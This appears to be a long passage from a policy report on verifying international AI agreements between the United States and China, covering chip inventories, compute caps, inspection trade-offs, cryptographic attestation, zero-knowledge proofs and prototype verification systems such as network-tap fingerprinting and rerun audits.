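| Results of agreed tests | Limits on dangerous abilities | How capable unreleased models are | Follower, unless the results are only pass or fail |
| Code, data and weights | Bans on certain research or training methods | The know-how itself | Follower |

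*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a list of the clusters a country owns is much less useful to a rival than a record of how the country uses them, because the record would contain model weights and algorithms. A rival could use the list to choose targets for an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. Armed forces might still refuse to reveal where their clusters are, so Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built in containers, which the host could move to secret places while equipment inside kept reporting the chips' activity to the rival.

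Power meters and similar sensors can estimate how much computing a cluster does, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. A sensor on every chip would require millions of devices. One on every rack would be cheaper and would probably reveal less, but its estimates would be rougher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that such measurements could reliably identify a training run that a government was trying to disguise. They might still show when large jobs start and how often they crash. This information could be more damaging to a follower that struggles to keep its chips working than to the leader, though a leader with unusually efficient clusters would also reveal something useful to its rivals.

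A data center can show that no training run exceeded a limit by accounting for enough of its chips' time that too little is left for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. In 90 days they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a forbidden run would need only 3.2% of the site's work, and sensors with a 5% error could miss it. If the limit were 10²⁵, the run would need 32%. A stricter limit therefore requires more precise inspection, which will often reveal more.

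Inspectors can check these accounts by rerunning pieces of the declared work. The check gives a yes or no, but it requires the code, data and weights. The studies therefore propose rerunning these pieces in a special data center that both sides help to secure, which Harack and colleagues would put on neutral ground. Only the result would leave the data center. If this worked, neither side would learn how the other trains its models, but the leader could lose its most valuable secrets at once if the security failed.

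*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a way to check for large training runs without handling any code. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a little data in and out of the group. Many such groups could still answer questions, but they could not efficiently combine to train a large model. Inspectors would need to visit the site to check that nobody had added faster connections. The owner would also be unable to use those chips for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

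Agreed tests could show whether a model has a dangerous ability, if the tests are good enough and inspectors can be sure they are testing the right model. The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions can prepare a model to pass. Detailed scores for the leader's unreleased model would show the follower what is already possible. A simple pass or fail would reveal much less, but the leader would also learn less about how close the follower is.

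A ban on research into better algorithms would require the most access. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, about half the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss so few. One of the paper's suggestions is to put full-time auditors inside AI companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to have an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations. But even a report of a violation could reveal to a rival that a new training algorithm exists and which company has it.

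### Protecting secrets when the evidence is unclear

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips that could attest to what the chips ran. Two use devices outside the chips, one to read the traffic between them and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Extra layers make cheating harder but create more ways for secrets to leak. If three layers each caught half of all violations independently, together they would catch 87.5%. If each also had an independent 2% chance of exposing a serious secret, the chance of at least one exposure would be almost 6%.

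Sometimes the results will be unclear. The study suggests that inspectors could then ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, and demand more detailed test results. As a last resort, they could read the code themselves. This order is sensible, but a follower that wanted to see the leader's code could insist that the results were unclear. The leader could do the same, but would learn less. An agreement could limit how often each side may escalate, or let only inspectors from third countries see the code. Governments may also be reluctant to use such powers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

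Delaying inspections can also protect secrets, and Harack and colleagues list the length of the delay among the things governments would have to negotiate. If a follower would learn a training method by other routes in six months, an inspector who has to wait four months to see it could help the follower get it only two months sooner. But a forbidden training run might be over before the four months are up.

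Most of the technology for these protections isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that governments could get around the chip features and the outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Harack thinks existing chips can protect commercial models well enough during verification, but would not rely on them to keep state secrets from the United States or China. A frontier model's weights may be closer to a state secret than to an ordinary commercial product. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make verifying data centers practical.

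### When a chip count exposes the follower

A chip count could expose the follower more than the leader, which is the opposite of the realist objection. It reveals almost nothing about how the leader trains its models, but it could reveal a lot that the follower wants to hide.

Outsiders already know more about who owns the leader's chips than about who owns China's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. A full Chinese inventory would show Washington which companies are short of chips, how many Huawei chips they really use, and perhaps which chips were smuggled. It might also reveal that China had been exaggerating its power, which Harack and colleagues mention as a possible accidental result of inspecting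 a state.

A chip count could widen the lead, because the United States could use it to tighten export controls where they would have the most effect. On the earlier assumptions about AI progress, losing 10% of its computing power would set the follower back about half a month, roughly what the leader lost to inspection in the example with a seven-month lead.

This removes one of Washington's reasons to refuse inspection but gives Beijing a new reason to refuse. The two governments could agree to declare only the total performance of their chips, without serial numbers or suppliers, but inspectors would then find it harder to check the declaration against sales records. Washington could also promise not to use the inventory to prosecute smugglers or tighten controls. Beijing would have little reason to believe this promise, because American officials would still have the information.

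The inventory might also show that China has more chips than Washington thought. That would strengthen China's negotiating position, but it could make American leaders less willing to slow down. The follower would still learn from the leader's inventory, for example how large a cluster the leader is preparing for its next model.

### What narrow targets miss

Fixed limits on computing become less effective as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Under its proposal, the ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would not monitor training runs below 10²². If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years,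 and anyone with the chips could train it without telling the inspectors. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

For this reason, the proposal also restricts research, which again requires the most revealing kinds of inspection. The leader has to choose between a narrow agreement that becomes less effective over time and a more durable one that could expose its know-how. The proposal takes the second option, accepting that the United States would give up its lead and that verification could leak secrets, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that any fixed limit could last indefinitely. It presents verification more as a way to understand new abilities early and prepare defenses before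 they spread.

Inspecting declared sites also reveals nothing directly about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller ones are much harder to find, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if a government were actively hiding it. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today could need only 10,000 in about two years. The detection threshold of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

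Counting declared chips helps limit what could be hidden, because the total supply is finite. If a country has 2 million chips and inspectors account for 95% of them, at most 100,000 are left for secret projects. But smuggling makes the total uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, which would allow a large hidden cluster.

Growing computing power can weaken an agreement even if algorithms stop improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop developing better AI but keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would take 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it waited two years, the added chips would cut that to less than six months. As the catch-up time shrinks, the leader has less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter cheating.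 Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the harm from leaked secrets, which would shorten the time the agreement is worthwhile for the leader.

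### Equal access or equal assurance?

Equal assurance is an alternative to equal access. It allows inspections to differ as long as each side is equally confident that the other is complying.

Suppose the leader has 10 million chips and the follower has 1 million, and either might secretly replace 10,000 of them with dummies to use the real ones elsewhere. Inspectors testing chips at random would need to check about 300 in the follower's country and about 3,000 in the leader's to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If each side could test only 300, equal access would favor the leader, which would still have a 95% chance of catching the follower, while the follower would have only a 26% chance of catching the leader.

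Equal assurance would sometimes mean inspecting the follower more, such as when it is harder to monitor from outside. The two sides might also need different methods. Washington might trust an attestation from an Nvidia chip but not one from a Huawei chip, while Beijing might trust only the Huawei chip. Devices outside the chips, which both sides could examine, would avoid part of this problem.

The main objection to equal assurance is that it may be unfair in practice. Anyone can count visits, but only a government knows how confident it is, and it can always say it needs to see more. To prove a rival was exaggerating its doubts, a government would have to show how much the rival's satellites and spies already reveal. Beijing might also see a demand for extra inspectors as another unequal treaty.

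The two governments could instead agree to apply the same formula to both, such as requiring enough random tests to have a 95% chance of finding 10,000 dummy chips. Both would have the same formal rights, though the number of tests would differ. The formula would leave out what each side learns from satellites and spies, so their confidence would still differ somewhat. But neither government would have to disclose its intelligence or accept a rule that its rival did not.

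## Technical tests of cryptographic attestation

Even a narrow target may require a company to produce its code, data and weights. Cryptographic tools can check such records without handing them to the other side. Researchers have tested some of these tools on small models, but much of the equipment for a whole data center exists only as a design.

### Checking one training run

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations. An American company declares a 90-day run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese government wants to check that figure. The company is the prover and the Chinese government is the verifier.

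The company first commits itself to its records by hashing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same hash. The company divides its run into 10,000 periods of about 13 minutes. For each one it stores the code, the data, and the weights at the start and end, and sends China only the hash. If it later alters a record, the hash will no longer match. But the company could have hashed a false record, so China still has to find out whether the records are true.

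China therefore issues a random challenge. Once it has all the hashes, it picks 300 of the 10,000 periods and asks for the records behind them. If the company falsified a fraction p of the periods, the chance that k random picks include at least one false record is about:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the periods are false, 300 picks have a 95% chance of including a false one. The company could falsify a single period and escape detection 97% of the time, but one period contains less than a ten-thousandth of the operations that the cap allows. The order of events is essential because if the company knew in advance which periods China would pick, it could make sure that those records were honest.

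The company takes the records to a jointly secured facility like the one in the design studies instead of giving them to China. Computers there check the hashes, rerun the 300 periods and report only whether the results match. The rerun covers 3% of the original work, so a facility with a tenth of the company's chips would need 27 days. The results may differ slightly from the originals, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. The facility has to tolerate small differences or honest companies will fail, but if it tolerates too much, a dishonest company might get away with tampering.

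An attestation could replace some of the reruns. The chip signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. However, an attestation shows only which code ran. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating it as evidence that the code followed the right rules about what to disclose. China would similarly need to know that the code counted operations correctly, and the company would need to know that it reported only that count.

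A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing more. The company would prove that it has records matching the hashes, that they describe a correctly executed run, and that the run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. China could check the proof without the records going to a shared facility. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of this kind for language model training. Its security analysis puts an upper bound on the chance that an auditor will accept false arithmetic, a false entry from a lookup table, or a record that the prover changed after committing to it.

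These proofs are very slow to produce, because the prover has to add a lot of cryptographic work to every elementary step of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. At that rate, the company's chips would need almost 250 years to prove the whole 90-day run. Proving only the 300 sampled periods would take more than seven years.

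Some checks may be impossible to do this way at any speed. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for all claims that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory experiment. In one of their examples, a company has designed a secret drug. A business partner needs a sample to test it, but can analyze the sample to learn the drug's structure.

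Counting operations is an ordinary computation, so this result does not affect a cap on training runs. It could affect a ban on dangerous abilities, if experts have to judge what a model can do. The obstacle disappears if the experts sign their answers, because the prover can then use the signatures in its proof. But the experts would still see the questions, and both governments would have to trust them.

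### The idea in nuclear arms control

Inspecting nuclear weapons can also reveal secrets. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspections under the INF Treaty included the use of neutron detectors to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. A treaty limiting warheads themselves might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but a detailed neutron image could reveal how to build one.

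In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm this without producing the image. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with a count of 700, and loads the others so that each should also reach 1,000. With a real warhead, every detector then reads about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake let 450 neutrons through to the first detector, it would read 1,150.

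The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which loaded detectors to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real. In 2016 a group that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on steel and aluminum cubes in place of warheads. The method could detect a wrong arrangement of the cubes without recording the right one.

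The experiment shows that a measurement can establish a fact about a secret object while revealing very little else. But the method compares an object with a genuine example, which works for warheads because those of one type are nearly identical. No two training runs are that similar, so a verifier has no standard run for comparison and has to check the computation itself.

### Prototypes on real models

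Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system that combines hashes, random challenges and reruns. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) when the company keeps the weights secret. The company hashes its records as it trains. The customer later picks pieces at random, and an enclave, a protected part of a processor, reruns them and reports only the result. Large models do not fit in an enclave, so the system divides the model into groups of layers and the training into steps, and checks one small piece at a time.

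The tests covered several open models. For Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, keeping the records made training 11% to 28% slower, depending on the size of the pieces. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 179 to 304 gigabytes, and rerunning one piece took 30 seconds to two minutes. Training entirely inside an enclave would be far slower. A much smaller image model took 31 times as long that way.

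The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how much of the training it affects. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues calculated that checking 5% of the pieces would be 99.3% likely to catch a company that skipped half the training steps. If the company altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the pieces would catch it only 50% to 75% of the time. The difficulty of catching small changes matters less for a cap on the size of training runs, because a company would have to hide a lot of computation to break the cap.

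Rounding also made it harder to check a model's answers. In one widely used low-precision number format, harmless rounding errors were about as large as the changes caused by some deliberate tampering. A more precise format clearly separated the two.

Rival governments would need to hide more than this system does. Its customers supply the training data and settings, so only the weights are secret from them. In an agreement between the United States and China, the data and settings would be among the most valuable secrets. A frontier run would also need much more storage. At 8 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, so saving the weights for each of the 10,000 periods in the earlier example would take 10 petabytes, not counting the data and other records.

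*ReplayAudit* (2026) is another system for checking outsourced fine-tuning. Its current version gives the auditor the saved weights, internal states and batches of training data for the section being rerun. Hiding them is a goal for a later version. Sharing them may be acceptable between a customer and a supplier, but between rival states it would reveal the know-how that the audit was supposed to protect.

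Anchuri and colleagues found a way to check inference, the running of a finished model, that takes much less computation. The prover commits to all the internal values the model calculated to produce an answer. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from the answer back to the question, and checks the arithmetic at one point in each layer. If the prover has substituted a different model, the committed values will not fit the weights of the promised one.

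The tests ran the method on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a single consumer graphics card. An existing zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one answer, whereas committing to the values with this method took 5.8 milliseconds. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds with the existing system and 12 milliseconds with this method. The tests also included attempts to forge internal values that would pass, and none came close in about 3.5 million path checks. This is good evidence that the method resists the attacks tried, but it isn't a mathematical guarantee.

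The faster method saves time partly by giving up secrecy. Each check of one path reveals some of the model's weights, roughly 800,000 judging from the size of the proof. About 9,000 checks with no overlap would therefore reveal all 7 billion. Random checks would overlap, so it would take more than that, but a leader still could not safely let its rival run this check every few minutes for a year. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge protection, and they expect the method would still be much faster than existing systems.

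Laboratories have begun to use similar protections when testing models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models inside cryptographically secure environments. The developer cannot see the questions in advance, which would remove one of the problems that Harack saw in testing a rival's models. But a company and an outside evaluator have less reason to attack each other's systems than two rival states do.

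### Recording everything that leaves the building

Reruns can show that a company's records are accurate, but not that they are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to put on every data cable between an AI data center and the outside world. It would hash everything passing in or out and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the data behind them for checking in a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handled.

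The device is meant to make it very hard to get results out of the data center without leaving a record. It would not stop anyone from doing secret work inside, so a company could train a forbidden model there and then be unable to use it elsewhere.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. A simple glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the company can inspect every bit sent to the verifier and confirm that only hashes are sent. The verifier uses its own splitters to check that the company has not interfered. The device also needs random numbers that neither side can choose, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

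The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be relatively cheap. So far they have only published a specification and run a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Google already processes network traffic at 37 gigabits a second on a single server, so speed may not be the hardest problem.

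A dishonest operator might still be able to hide information in the answers a model sends to its users. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the most serious gap, and they think closing it depends largely on making reruns match the original answers exactly, which is already possible when the hardware, software and other conditions are the same. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables. Somebody has to check that, so the device would reduce what inspectors need to see but would not replace physical inspection.

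*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, recommends a similar system because it could be quick to add to existing data centers. In that version, the secure facility would report its findings only in a format both sides had agreed on in advance. *If you can't trust then verify* calls its version the "Glass Perimeter". The Glass Perimeter is also at an early stage of development, but most of the remaining work seems to be combining existing technologies at a reasonable cost.

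Even very rare errors could make false alarms a problem for any of these systems. If China checked 3,200 records a day and one honest record in 100,000 failed by accident, it would get a false alarm about once a month. Repeating the failed check would clear up many of these, but the two governments would need to know the error rate before signing an agreement.

Two trials on real servers should help. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 server racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Lucid's testbed is closer to what governments need than a test by a system's own designers, because the people running it have no reason to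 be lenient. Amodo's description of the two projects gives no results yet.

| Work | Stage | Scale and cost | What the verifier would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Working prototype | 14 billion parameters; training 11% to 28% slower | Whether the sampled pieces match |
| *ReplayAudit* | Working prototype | Controlled training runs on public data | Weights, internal states and data for the sampled sections |
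| Anchuri and colleagues | Working prototype | 7 billion parameters; 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Some weights and internal values at each check |
| Amodo | Pilot under construction | One rack of H200 chips | No results yet |
| Lucid Computing | Testbed in operation | Racks of H100 servers | No results yet |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Specification and software simulation | Designed for 100,000 chips or more | Hashes, then the results of reruns |

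Simpler measurements can support these systems but probably can't replace them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit was much tighter if the verifier could also rerun the declared work. Software can recognize AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites tests in which such software was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody in them was systematically trying to disguise the training.

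### Who makes the chip that signs?

Attestation requires the verifier to trust whoever made the chip. If an American data center sent China reports signed by Nvidia chips, China would have to trust that no American agency had a copy of the signing keys or could make the chips sign false statements. The United States would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei chips. Neither government could easily resolve these doubts by examining a chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey also found that the flaws such an adversary could introduce cannot be patched after the chips are in use.

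This is a problem for the leader as well as the follower. American companies might be willing to rely on Nvidia's attestations, which reveal very little, but if China rejects them, the United States may have to offer reruns or more access, which can expose more of its know-how.

The network device avoids this problem for the hashes, but the reruns still need chips. The verifier has to trust those chips to report the right result, and the prover has to trust them not to leak anything. Cankaya and colleagues suggest either using the same kind of chip as the original run while monitoring everything that leaves it, or imitating the chip's behavior in software. Software would be slower, so the two sides might use it only for a few disputed pieces.

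Equal inspection also requires tools that work on both countries' hardware. Jin, Anchuri and their colleagues tested their systems on Nvidia hardware, and Amodo and Lucid are using Nvidia chips too. None of this shows how well the same methods would work on a cluster of Huawei chips. If they worked only on Nvidia's, the leader could offer private checks at its data centers, but the follower could not do so at many of its own. The follower would then have to accept more intrusive inspections or offer weaker assurance.

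Hardware protection for a whole cluster also looks immature. Jin and colleagues write that enclaves are widely available on ordinary processors but inconsistently supported on specialized AI chips. Tinfoil (2026) sells confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it. It reports that on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, computation and memory run at full speed, but encryption slows communication between the AI chip and the main processor. The slowdown is small when the two communicate rarely and much larger when someone inspects the model's internals at every step. Training on thousands of chips also requires constant communication, so a test on one server may be a poor guide to the slowdown across a whole cluster.

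Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, including proof of training and meters inside chips that count operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. An agreement that depended on them could be five and a half to eight years away, many times as long as the current AI lead. Ansari also argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals, because no chip can withstand every attack by a state that physically holds it.

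### What a yes-or-no answer can reveal

If the protections hold, a verifier receives very little information. One yes-or-no answer a day carries at most 365 bits a year. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter contains about 8 trillion bits, so leaking its weights through the answers would take at least about 22 billion years. A 100-gigabit-per-second cable could carry them in 80 seconds. The main danger to the leader's model weights is therefore that the protections fail, and the cables and the people in the building pose a much greater risk than the agreed answers.

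But a single bit can matter strategically. Suppose China learns only whether an American company has started a training run above some very high threshold. Beijing could respond to a "yes" by starting an emergency program, even though it would have learned nothing about how to train the model. A leader hoping for a permanent advantage would not want to give its rival that warning.

A verifier can also combine repeated answers to learn something more precise. If it may choose a new threshold each time, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to place the size of a training run in one of 1,024 ranges. The agreement can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. A daily answer to "Did any run exceed 10²⁵ operations?" reveals much less.

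The timing of reports is harder to hide. If a data center sends an attestation whenever a job begins or ends, a year of reports would show how long the company's experiments last, how often it restarts them, and perhaps when a new model is nearly ready. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar leak in shared scientific computing, where the timing of jobs can reveal a research strategy even if the data and models stay secret. Sending reports on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, would hide much of this. But a breakdown that stopped the reports would still be visible, and Daley warns that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is.

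Daley's warning about what future AI systems could extract from stored data also applies to these reports, because better analysis makes harmless data more revealing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an advance that improves detection can also lower the ceiling on access. A zero-knowledge proof limits what a rival can learn from the proof itself, but not what it can infer by combining the answer with everything else it knows.

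Researchers can measure some of this leakage before governments sign an agreement. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced it in six limited verification tasks, but notes that these results don't show that a complete system would withstand a hostile state. Daley wants tests that cover repeated questions and combinations with other data, along with limits on how long a verifier may keep what it receives. Such tests can prove that a system leaks but can't rule out leaks, because a rival may later find a better attack than any the testers tried.
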